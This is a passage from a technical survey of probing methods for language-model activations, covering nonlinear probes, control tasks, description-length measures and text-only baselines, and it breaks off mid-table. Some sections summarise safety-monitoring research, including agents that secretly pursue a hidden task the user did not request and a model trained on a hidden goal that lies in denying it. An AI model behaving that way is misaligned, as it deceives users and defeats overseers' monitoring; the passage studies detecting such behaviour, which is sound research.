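This is also a practical problem for concept erasure. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, note that nonlinear predictors can still recover a property after linear erasure, and propose matching the entire distribution of activations across labels instead of just the averages. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) checks erased activations with a small neural network and with separate linear probes for each value of a second label. The second check, which resembles splitting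 Othello games into odd and even moves, showed that a linear probe on all the data could barely detect a property that linear probes could still detect within each part.

No one has a comparable guarantee against nonlinear probes in general. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear predictor without damaging the rest of the activations is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. Earlier attempts used kernels, a standard way to make linear methods nonlinear, but while they blocked the kernel they were designed for, they often failed against others. Each family of nonlinear probes also has its own ceiling.

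Erased activations are artificial, of course, so nobody should conclude from them that models naturally hide properties from linear probes.

Some features are nonlinear in a milder way. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Engels and colleagues on features that need more than one dimension. The best-known example is the days of the week, which several language models arrange in a circle. Suppose day k, numbered from 0 to 6, lies at (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). A linear probe with one output per day can identify every day, because each point is the farthest of the seven in its own direction. But a linear regression that predicts the number k explains only 66% of the variance in k, because days 0 and 6 are neighbours on the circle but have the most distant numbers. As in Othello, changing the label solves the problem, because a linear probe can predict the cosine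 and sine exactly.

A linear probe may also be looking in the wrong place. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small transformers on invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with six facts such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They then trained almost-linear probes on the last layer to predict each fact at different points in the biography. (The probes were only "almost" linear because they included a small adjustment to the model's input embeddings.)

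When the model had seen only one version of each biography, with the facts always in the same order, the probe correctly predicted a person's employer about 2% of the time, close to the 1.5% from always guessing the most common employer. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% immediately before the employer's name appeared. The model had memorised the fact but could produce it only after reading the preceding sentences. With five differently worded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe correctly predicted nearly every fact as soon as the model had read the person's name.

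The fine-tuning results suggest that this fact was not hidden in a nonlinear code, so a nonlinear probe at the name would probably have failed too. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models with one biography per person answered only 9.7% correctly, compared with 96.6% for those with five shuffled biographies. The usual fine-tuning made only limited updates to the weights, but the one-biography models also failed on the second half when fine-tuning could change every weight. The fact was in the model's weights, but the model had not retrieved it when it reached the name.

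### How much nonlinear probes gain in practice

Oldfield and colleagues compared several kinds of probe at detecting harmful requests. Their own proposal, the truncated polynomial classifier, starts with an ordinary linear probe and adds terms of higher degree:

score = b + w·h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·h)ᵏ

Here k runs from 2 to the chosen degree, and r indexes the directions uₖᵣ used at that degree (64 in their main experiments). Each term projects the activations onto one direction, raises the result to the power k, and multiplies it by a weight λₖᵣ. Degree 2 is enough for XOR, because (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂. They train one degree at a time and freeze the earlier ones, so users can stop after any degree. Stopping after the first gives the original linear probe.

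The probes were trained on about 87,000 prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset that includes many prompts written to evade safety filters, with a fifth set aside for validation. The test set had 1,700 prompts. Each probe's input was the average of the activations over all the tokens in a prompt. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags. A bilinear probe uses only products of pairs of activations.

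| Test F1 (%) | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Bilinear | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| Small neural network | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Polynomial, degree 5 | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe by between 0.04 and 1.35 points. On Qwen3 the two were effectively tied, and the bilinear probe and the neural network did slightly worse than the linear probe. The gains were larger for some categories of harmful prompt, up to 10% in accuracy on certain models. The extra terms are apparently unnecessary for easy prompts. When Oldfield and colleagues used the higher degrees only for prompts that the lower degrees didn't classify with confidence, they often matched the full polynomial with little more computation than a linear probe requires.

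Changing the data affected scores much more than changing the probe. The linear probes scored between 95 and 98 on validation prompts drawn from the same set as the training prompts. On the separate test set, they lost 10 to 12 points, and the nonlinear probes lost about as much. On Qwen3, the polynomial probe's 1.85-point lead in validation almost disappeared on the test set. The polynomial probe may have learned patterns specific to the training set. If so, it is a better guide to the ceiling on that dataset than to what the model represents more generally.

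Nonlinear probes can also be more selective about where they look. The average over a prompt's tokens is still a linear function of the activations, and it dilutes anything that appears in only a few places. An attention probe instead learns which tokens to weight heavily:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v·hₜ), with aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

The vector v measures the property at each token, and q determines how much weight the token gets. Suppose one token in a thousand has a value of 10 along v and the others have zero. Averaging gives a score of 0.01. If q equals v, the attention probe gives that token 96% of the weight, and the score is about 9.6. Attention weighting helps most when the evidence is a single sentence or action in a long transcript.

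The largest recent comparison is by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a statement that contradicts something the model has good reason to believe, and trained four kinds of probe on nine models. All the probes used the same six layers:

| Probe | What it reads | How it combines the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | One token, each layer separately | Averages a linear probe per layer |
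| MLP ensemble | One token, each layer separately | Averages a small neural network per layer |
| Covariance probe (EFC) | Many tokens, all six layers | Classifies from averages and from how activations vary together |
| Axial probe | Many tokens, all six layers | A small transformer that attends over tokens and then over layers |

The main test used SHADE-Arena, a set of environments in which an AI agent works on an ordinary task and in some runs also pursues a hidden one that the user didn't ask for. The probes had to flag the steps after the agent began the hidden task. On the larger models, the four probes' AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other, except on Kimi K3, where the linear ensemble scored 0.89, the MLP ensemble 0.94, and the covariance and axial probes both 0.98.

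The two ensembles read the same tokens and layers, so the 0.05 difference between them on Kimi K3 comes from nonlinearity within a layer. The other 0.04 could come from reading more tokens, from combining layers, or from the probes' greater flexibility. Kimi K3 keeps a longer record of its reasoning in its transcripts, and Hollinsworth and colleagues checked whether this explained the gap. It apparently didn't, since no gap appeared when they kept the reasoning for another model, Nemotron-3.

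The linear ensemble also did as well as the others at detecting politically motivated falsehoods from models developed in China. All four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The probes that read many tokens and layers were consistently better in a third test, in which a hint led a model to change an answer it had given all ten times without the hint. Small differences can matter at this level, because raising an AUROC from 0.93 to 0.98 reduces the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 7% to 2%.

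The linear probes may have done well partly because the model had already combined the relevant evidence before the probes read it. In these tests the researchers often added a question at the end, such as whether the agent had done anything the user didn't request, and supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn. The score was the difference between the two. As the model processed the question and answer, its layers may have gathered the evidence at the last token, where a weighted sum can read it. On the larger Qwen models, adding the question made every kind of probe better at detecting political falsehoods.

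More flexible probes usually also need more labels, as Wu and Wei found with their all-layer probe. Oldfield and colleagues did not test their polynomials on small datasets, but they expect the polynomials to need stronger regularisation there.

### When the probe does the computing

The opposing worry is that a nonlinear probe may work out the answer for itself. Nanda gives an extreme version: a sufficiently powerful "probe" could extract the list of Othello moves from the activations and then compute the board from scratch. (A flexible probe can also memorise its training labels, which is a separate problem.)

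XOR shows that there is no sharp boundary between reading a label from the activations and computing it in the probe. If the activations contain x₁ and x₂, a probe with a product term gets the label right, but the multiplication happens in the probe. Whether the model "represents" the label is then partly a matter of definition. In Othello-GPT, the nonlinear colour probe probably did one such multiplication, which seems harmless because the model had already done the difficult part of working out which discs had flipped. A probe that simulated sixty moves would be doing that part itself. Restricting probes to weighted sums limits how much they can compute, but it also makes them miss answers that are only one step of computation away.

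Li and colleagues' random-network baseline partly tests whether the nonlinear probe computes the board itself. On that network, the nonlinear probe did little better than the linear one, so a probe of that size evidently could not work out the board from poorly organised activations. Its success on the trained model must therefore be largely due to the model's own computation. The probe may still contribute a step that becomes easy only once the model has organised the activations.

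Another approach is to test the probe where the text cannot reveal the answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. One had been trained to pursue it, so its denial was a lie, and the other had not. They removed the models' written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. The axial probe, the most flexible of the four, still distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Its training examples included only falsehoods that a reader could identify from the transcript or general knowledge, so its labels could not have taught it which model had which goal. The probe therefore needed information from the models' activations that was not in the text, however much computing it did itself.

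For a safety monitor, it may not matter whether the model or the probe does the last step of the computation, if the monitor is accurate on new cases. It matters a great deal for claims about what the model represents, where a nonlinear probe's higher score is harder to interpret than a linear probe's lower score.

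## Has the probe read the answer or learned the task itself?

A probe learns from its labels as well as from the model's activations, so a high score doesn't always mean the model has worked out the property. The probe may have memorised the answers instead. Restricting probes to weighted sums doesn't prevent this, because activations have thousands of dimensions. Researchers usually check for memorisation by training the same probe on random labels, or on activations from a model with random weights.

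### How much a linear probe can memorise

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe divides activation space with a plane (strictly, a hyperplane). It fits the training labels perfectly if every "yes" lies on one side and every "no" on the other. There are 2^p ways to label p points. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the number of these that a plane through the origin can separate in N dimensions:

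separable labellings = 2 × Σ (p − 1 choose i), for i from 0 to N − 1

The formula holds for points in general position, meaning every set of N or fewer points is linearly independent. For example, four points in two dimensions have 16 labellings, and lines through the origin can separate 8 of them.

The proof in Orhan (2014), *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, adds one point at a time. Every labelling of p points that a plane can separate extends to at least one labelling of p + 1 points, because the plane puts the new point on one side or the other. It extends to two if a separating plane can pass through the new point, since a tiny tilt puts the point on either side. Requiring the plane to pass through a point removes one dimension, so the number of labellings that extend to two is the count for p points in N − 1 dimensions. Adding this to the count for p points in N dimensions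 gives the count for p + 1 points, and repeating the step gives the formula.

When there are no more points than dimensions, the sum includes every term and the plane can separate all 2^p labellings. When there are twice as many points as dimensions, the plane can separate exactly half of them. In 4,096 dimensions, a common length for activation vectors, a plane can fit any labelling of 4,096 points and half of all labellings of 8,192. (The constant b in the probe's formula acts as one extra dimension.) The share of labellings a plane can fit drops abruptly around this point, from about 98% for 8,000 points to about 1% for 8,400.

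Burns and colleagues trained their supervised probes on at most 600 examples per dataset, so those probes could probably have fitted any labels. A perfect fit to so few examples is no evidence that the model represents anything. Cover also considered how planes fitted to random labels classify a new point. In high dimensions, until there are about twice as many training points as dimensions, nearly every new point is ambiguous, meaning that some of the planes that fit the training set put it on one side and some on the other. With three times as many training points as dimensions, half of new points are still ambiguous. Cover's analysis left out the tendency of points with the same label to cluster, which lets a probe generalise from far fewer examples.

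### Why a held-out score doesn't settle the matter

Testing on new examples exposes memorising if the new examples have nothing in common with the old ones. A simple check is to shuffle the labels across examples and retrain. The probe may still fit its training set, but it should do no better than chance on the test set. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, did this with probes that predicted whether two countries share a border. The probes were right 81–87% of the time with the true labels and about 50% of the time with shuffled ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a similar contrast for small models that track whether a running count is odd or even. Probes trained on the true labels had nearly perfect accuracy, while those trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%.

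Shuffling shows that the score depends on a real relationship between the activations and the labels, but that relationship may be a shortcut. Countries recur across pairs, so a probe could learn that pairs containing Iceland are never neighbours and apply this to new pairs. Shuffling removes this pattern, so the control can't measure how much the shortcut helps. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark a random answer letter, and this control has the same limitation. The letters are independent of each other, so the expected accuracy on held-out questions is chance, however flexible the probe is.

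The problem is especially serious for probes that label individual words. Suppose the task is to predict parts of speech. The test sentences are new, but most of their words also appear in the training sentences. If "dog" was always a noun in the training sentences, the probe can learn to identify the word from the activations and label it a noun. This works on held-out sentences even if the model represents nothing about grammar.

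### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do this. They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which people have marked each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew a random tag, with common tags drawn more often. They then relabelled the whole collection so that every occurrence of a word had that word's random tag, whatever the sentence. The result might look like this:

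| Word | the | dog | chased | the | ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | noun |
| Control tag | verb | adverb | noun | verb | preposition |

In this control task, "the" is tagged as a verb both times, and the probe could not have inferred that from the word's meaning or grammar. It can get the tag right only by identifying the word and using the tag it memorized in training. No probe can do better than chance on words missing from the training set, so the best possible accuracy is slightly below 100%.

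The last step is to train the same kind of probe, on the same activations, once with the real tags and once with the control tags. Selectivity is the difference:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo. A linear probe scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The neural probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising the control task's random labels, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

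The linear probe's 71.2% is also surprisingly high. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 entries, which by Cover's formula is enough to fit arbitrary labels to roughly one or two thousand words, and common words make up most of any text. So linearity alone doesn't stop a probe from memorizing labels. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, argues that it doesn't need control tasks, partly because its probe is a single linear layer. That reason would not be enough for part-of-speech tagging.

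Hewitt and Liang then tried to make the probes more selective:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural, 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
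| Neural, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to constrain probes, but it didn't reliably make the neural probes more selective. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 nearly quadrupled selectivity while lowering accuracy by 0.1 points. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also increased selectivity at the right strength. Training on fewer sentences did too, because the probe needs less text to learn the general rules of grammar than to memorise a vocabulary. Stopping training early made little difference.

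These remedies worked less well on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on in the sentence's grammatical tree. The control version randomly assigns each word to attach to itself, the first word or the last word, and keeps that assignment in every sentence. Training on fewer sentences greatly reduced accuracy on the real task, and the neural probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

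Compressing the activations also limits how much a probe can memorise. As a control, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) multiplies each activation vector by a random matrix to reduce it to 64 numbers. A linear probe on 64 numbers can fit only half of the possible labellings of 128 points, so if it still does well on thousands of examples, it must have found a regular pattern.

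### Comparing layers

Selectivity can reverse the ranking of two layers. Earlier studies had found that probes on ELMo's first layer tag parts of speech slightly better than probes on its second, and had taken this as a sign that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with a baseline that kept ELMo's trained word vectors but passed them through untrained layers:

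| Activations | Linear: accuracy (%) | Linear: selectivity | Neural: accuracy (%) | Neural: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The second layer has lower accuracy but higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors, and that probes there get some of their accuracy from knowing the word. The control task supports the view that the second layer did learn something about parts of speech, even though the neural probe is slightly less accurate there than on the untrained layers. Words are harder to identify in the second layer, so to nearly match its accuracy on the untrained layers, the probe has to rely more on something ELMo learned.

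### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction that control tasks are meant to test, calling the choice between reading out an answer and learning the task a "false dichotomy". In their view, if some function of the activations gives the right label, the information is there, however much of that function the probe had to learn. They also ask why memorising should count against a probe, since people learn the words of a language largely by memorising them. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training, or the most common tag for a new word. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, whether or not they are good at grammar. Control tasks also don't look much like language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in a control task.

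Hewitt and Liang noticed that neural probes often labelled singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural, and that linear probes did this less. They suspected that the neural probe had combined separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name into a distinction the model hadn't made. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the more accurate probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so it is less likely to give a misleading picture of the model.

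Pimentel and colleagues are right if the aim is to measure mutual information, but mutual information can't distinguish a trained model from a random one, so it can't show what a model has learned. They accept that a good representation might make information easier to extract, and call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

Another objection is to the claim that only the probe can learn a control task. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested that claim by repeating the part-of-speech experiment on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They used a linear probe, a neural probe, and a prompting method that trains a short prefix of vectors and lets the frozen model produce the tag.

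| Model and method | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2, linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| Trained GPT-2, neural probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| Trained GPT-2, prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| Random GPT-2, linear probe | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |
| Random GPT-2, neural probe | 47.9 | 45.7 | 2.2 |
| Random GPT-2, prompting | 13.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |

Control accuracy depends on more than the probe's capacity, because it differed between the two models, falling by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the neural probe and 67 for prompting. GPT-2 can't have represented the random tags, but it made words easier to identify, and memorising the tags depends on that. Hewitt and Liang's explanation of the ELMo layers relies on the same effect, so the result doesn't invalidate their method. But selectivity is easiest to interpret when comparing probes on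 the same activations, because between layers or models it can change when words become easier or harder to identify, even if the grammatical information stays the same.

The two kinds of control also disagree about prompting. Going by selectivity, it is the worst of the three methods. Going by the random model, it is the best, because there it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%). *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent as long as the control is random. Replacing the whole model with a random one is evidently a different test. Its result also depends on which weights are random. ELMo's untrained layers, fed with trained word vectors, supported an accuracy of 96.3%, while the fully random GPT-2 supported only 38.8%. (The experiments also differed in their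 data and training, so this isn't a clean comparison.)

Selectivity can be negative even for a property that the model is clearly learning. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) followed two models through training and found that selectivity stayed negative for two measures of sentence structure, the length of a grammatical link and a word's depth in the tree. These depend on the whole sentence, whereas the control depends only on the word, which a linear probe can easily read. Selectivity still rose steadily as the models trained. For tasks about short word sequences, the same study used training and test sets with no sequences in common. Memorising was then useless, the control probes did worse than a constant guess, and selectivity was higher than the score on the real task. When such a split is possible, it prevents this kind of memorising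 directly, and the control adds little.

### Counting the labels a probe needs

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure of how much effort it takes to reach a probe's accuracy. In its setup, Alice has a set of activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With K possible labels and no probe, each label takes log₂ K bits. A probe that predicts the labels well reduces the number of bits needed to send them, but Bob needs the same probe to decode the labels.

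In the online version of the method, both of them train it as they go. Alice sends a small first block of labels at full price. They each train a probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to encode the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end:

code length = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The first block takes 100 bits. If the probe's loss is 0.4 bits per label on the second block and 0.2 on the third, the total is 100 + 120 + 120 = 340 bits. For another probe with a loss of 0.9 on the second block and 0.2 on the third, the total is 490 bits. Both probes reach the same loss on the third block, but the second needed more labels to get there.

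Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a neural probe that had two hidden layers. Without a probe, encoding the labels would have taken about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Code length, real / control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (no context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

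On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. The probe could memorise them, though only after seeing many labels. Across the ten probe configurations tested on the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

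A second version of the method counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and removes units that take more bits to describe than they save. On the model's first layer, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the control tags. This method finds a suitable probe size during training, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to find one by trial and error.

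Code length also separates trained models from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. For part-of-speech tagging on a larger dataset, a probe on the first layer of trained ELMo was 97.8% accurate, compared with 95.7% when the layers above the word vectors were random. The code was about 50% longer for the random version, and nearly twice as long for labelling types of phrase.

The two approaches still disagree about which ELMo layer is better. The second layer is more selective, but the first has the shorter code for the real tags. This is because a layer scores higher on selectivity if it makes words hard to memorise, while the code length for the real task doesn't depend on the control. If the question is how easily a probe can learn parts of speech from a layer, the first layer is better. Code length is therefore a reasonable answer to the call for a definition of ease of extraction.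 It isn't a ceiling either, because the bits it saves on average give only a lower bound on mutual information, as a probe's log loss does.

### A current example: chain-of-thought activations

Recent studies adapt control tasks to whatever a probe could exploit in their own data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B while the models reasoned step by step through questions from 25 tasks. They copied the activation vector from each token of the reasoning into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. They then trained linear probes to predict the label from the vector alone.

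Vectors from the same chain of reasoning are very similar, so they split the data by question, and no probe was tested on a chain it had seen. But a shortcut remained. Earlier tokens succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could work out where in the chain a vector came from and predict the usual success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two control probes to measure this:

- The origin control gives every vector at the same position the same random label. A probe can only learn it by identifying the position.
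- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, but which questions succeed there becomes random.

In the table, the control scores for single tasks follow from the selectivities that the study reports:

| AUROC | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mean of 25 tasks | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
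| Qwen, mean of 25 tasks | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Llama, multi-step arithmetic | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama, navigation | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Qwen, causal judgement | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

On average, position accounts for little of the probes' success. The controls are still useful for comparing tasks. Llama's probes for arithmetic and navigation have almost the same AUROC, but predicting from success rates by position alone gives an AUROC of 0.70 in arithmetic and only 0.55 in navigation. Neither control tests whether the words written so far would have predicted the label just as well.

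### What selectivity can and cannot show

High selectivity is good evidence that a probe did more than memorise in the way the control allows. If a linear probe gets 97% of the real tags right but can memorise only 71% of the random ones, it must be using some regularity in the real tags that the random ones lack. Low selectivity is harder to interpret, because a probe that could have memorised its answers may still have found that regularity.

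Even a highly selective probe's score is not an upper limit on what the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang's most selective probes for grammatical trees were not their most accurate ones. With default settings, a probe that used only products of pairs of activations found the right word 89.0% of the time, compared with 93.9% for a neural probe with two hidden layers. The neural probe's selectivity was only 1.9 points, while the other probe's was 6.6. Treating the more selective probe's score as a ceiling would have set the ceiling about five points too low.

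High selectivity also doesn't show that the regularity comes from the model's processing of the sentence. Voita and Titov's probe got 93.7% of the real tags right from ELMo's word vectors, which contain no context. Many real tags follow from the word itself or its ending, and a probe can learn such patterns without memorising individual words.

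## How much of the score could be had without the model?

Most of the score can often be had without the model. A model's activations contain the words of its input, so a probe can learn which words go with which label and score well without using anything the model computed. Shuffled labels and held-out tests don't reveal this shortcut, so researchers compare the probe with a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the text.

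In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a linear probe was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a text expressed. With shuffled training labels, its accuracy was 10.6%, about the same as guessing. That 53-point gap overstates the model's contribution, because logistic regression on word counts reached 54.6%. A probe on the model's input embeddings (the vectors for each token before the first layer) reached 54.5%, so the layers added only about nine points.

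### Text-only baselines

The usual text-only baseline represents each text as a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. Each number is how often the word occurs in the text, weighted up for rare words and down for common ones (TF-IDF). Logistic regression then learns one weight per word, so the baseline is the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, with weighted word counts in place of activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also tries pairs of words, short sequences of characters and the length of the text, and uses the best of these as its baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats the strongest baseline.

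Safety probes sometimes score only slightly higher than classifiers that see only the text. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested both on sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear. On two datasets of each model's answers, the text-only classifiers had AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.91 and 0.97 for Gemma 3 12B. The probes scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher on Llama and 0.01 to 0.03 higher on Gemma. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word patterns alone gave AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for detecting toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Activations helped much more with sentiment, where they gave an AUROC of 0.97, 0.13 higher than word patterns.

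A probe on activations can also have an advantage over a text classifier when the data changes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a probe and a word-statistics classifier on synthetic conversations and tested both on other datasets, where the word-statistics classifier did much worse. This is a good reason to use the probe as a monitor, but it doesn't show how much of the probe's score on the synthetic conversations came from their wording.

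Comparing a probe with a text baseline is fair only if the baseline is given all the text the model has processed. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision to intervene barely beat the text baseline before the model reasoned and clearly beat it afterwards. The baseline apparently used only the prompt, so some of the later gain may come from the written reasoning, which a text classifier could also have used.

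A probe can beat a text baseline because the model adds knowledge from its training, or computation, that makes the label easier to extract. The activations can't contain information that the text lacks, because the data-processing inequality rules that out.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg turns the comparison into a scale. For numerical targets the scale uses R², the share of a target's variance that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 is perfect, and always predicting the average gives 0. Let T be the target, I the full input, and O a limited description of the input that the researcher chooses in advance. Then:

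floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in T once O is known. The floor is therefore the best R² that anyone could get from the limited description, and the ceiling is the best from the full input. The difference between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that a probe recovers:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

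A probe that only matches the floor has a U of 0, and one below the floor has a negative U.

This ceiling applies to every probe, linear or not. The prediction with the lowest mean squared error is the average value of T given the full input, and its R² is the ceiling. The model computes its activations from the input, so a probe's prediction is also a function of the input and can't exceed that R² except by luck on a finite test set. A supervised probe's own score is not guaranteed to be an upper limit on what other probes can score.

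Probes with very different raw scores can recover a similar share of the headroom between floor and ceiling. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a measure that depends on how much a gene's activity varies between cells. The probe's R² was 0.81 on one dataset, where the floor was 0.60, and 0.57 on another, where the floor was 0.13. Both ceilings were 0.97, so the probe recovered 57% of the headroom on the first dataset and 52% on the second.

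Garg also tested the method on an artificial task for which numerical integration gives the floor and ceiling exactly. Small transformers estimated the size of an effect from the results of 32 studies of it. Each study reports an estimate and a sampling variance σᵢ², which measures the estimate's error. The true effect also varies between studies, with a variance τ² that the model never receives. The best way to combine the studies is to weight study i by 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), and the probe had to predict the logarithm of the sum of these weights.

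Suppose there are two studies, with sampling variances of 0.1 and 0.4. If τ² is 0, their weights are 10 and 2.5, which sum to 12.5. If τ² is 0.4, the weights are 2 and 1.25, which sum to 3.25. The sampling variances are the same either way, so a good prediction requires inferring τ² from how widely the estimates are scattered. Garg therefore based the floor on the sampling variances alone and the ceiling on both the variances and the estimates.

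Garg then changed the data so that most of the variation came from sampling error. In the largest model, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the normalised scores are:

original data: U = (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.63 / 0.81 = 0.78

changed data: U = (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.31 / 0.38 = 0.82

Even a perfect predictor could reach only 0.47 on the new data, and the probe recovered about the same share of the headroom as before. The drop in raw scores is therefore not good evidence that the model's representation got worse.

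Headroom can shrink because the target depends less on the hidden quantity, which raises the floor, or because the data contains less information about that quantity, which lowers the ceiling. Here the floor barely rose, so most of the loss came from less informative data.

A steady U doesn't mean the model did its own task as well as before. On the original data, its error was 3% higher than that of an estimator given the true τ², but on the changed data it was about twice as high. Part of this increase may be because the model wasn't given τ², but it may also have made worse use of the information in its activations.

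### Published probes against a text floor

Garg next computed floors for four sets of published language-model probes, including those for Othello-GPT. For the other three, Garg trained several linear and nonlinear predictors on short sequences of characters or words from the input and used the best score as the floor. The predictors used the same kind of labels as the probes but no language model.

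The ceiling in these three comparisons is set to 1, not estimated. Estimating it for place names would require a predictor that already had the places' locations, which can't be learned from the probe's training labels. If the true ceiling is below 1, U comes out too low. For example, a probe with an R² of 0.91 and a floor of 0.61 has a U of 0.77 if the ceiling is 1, but 0.88 if it is 0.95. U could also be too high, because a better text classifier might raise the floor. U is therefore approximate, and when a probe's score is close to its floor, it is better to compare the two directly.

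In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on Llama-2's activations at the last token of each name. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of historical figures, artworks and headlines. Garg's floor used only sequences of two to four characters from the same names.

| R² | Spelling floor | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | U, 7B | U, 70B |
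|---|---|---|---|---|---|
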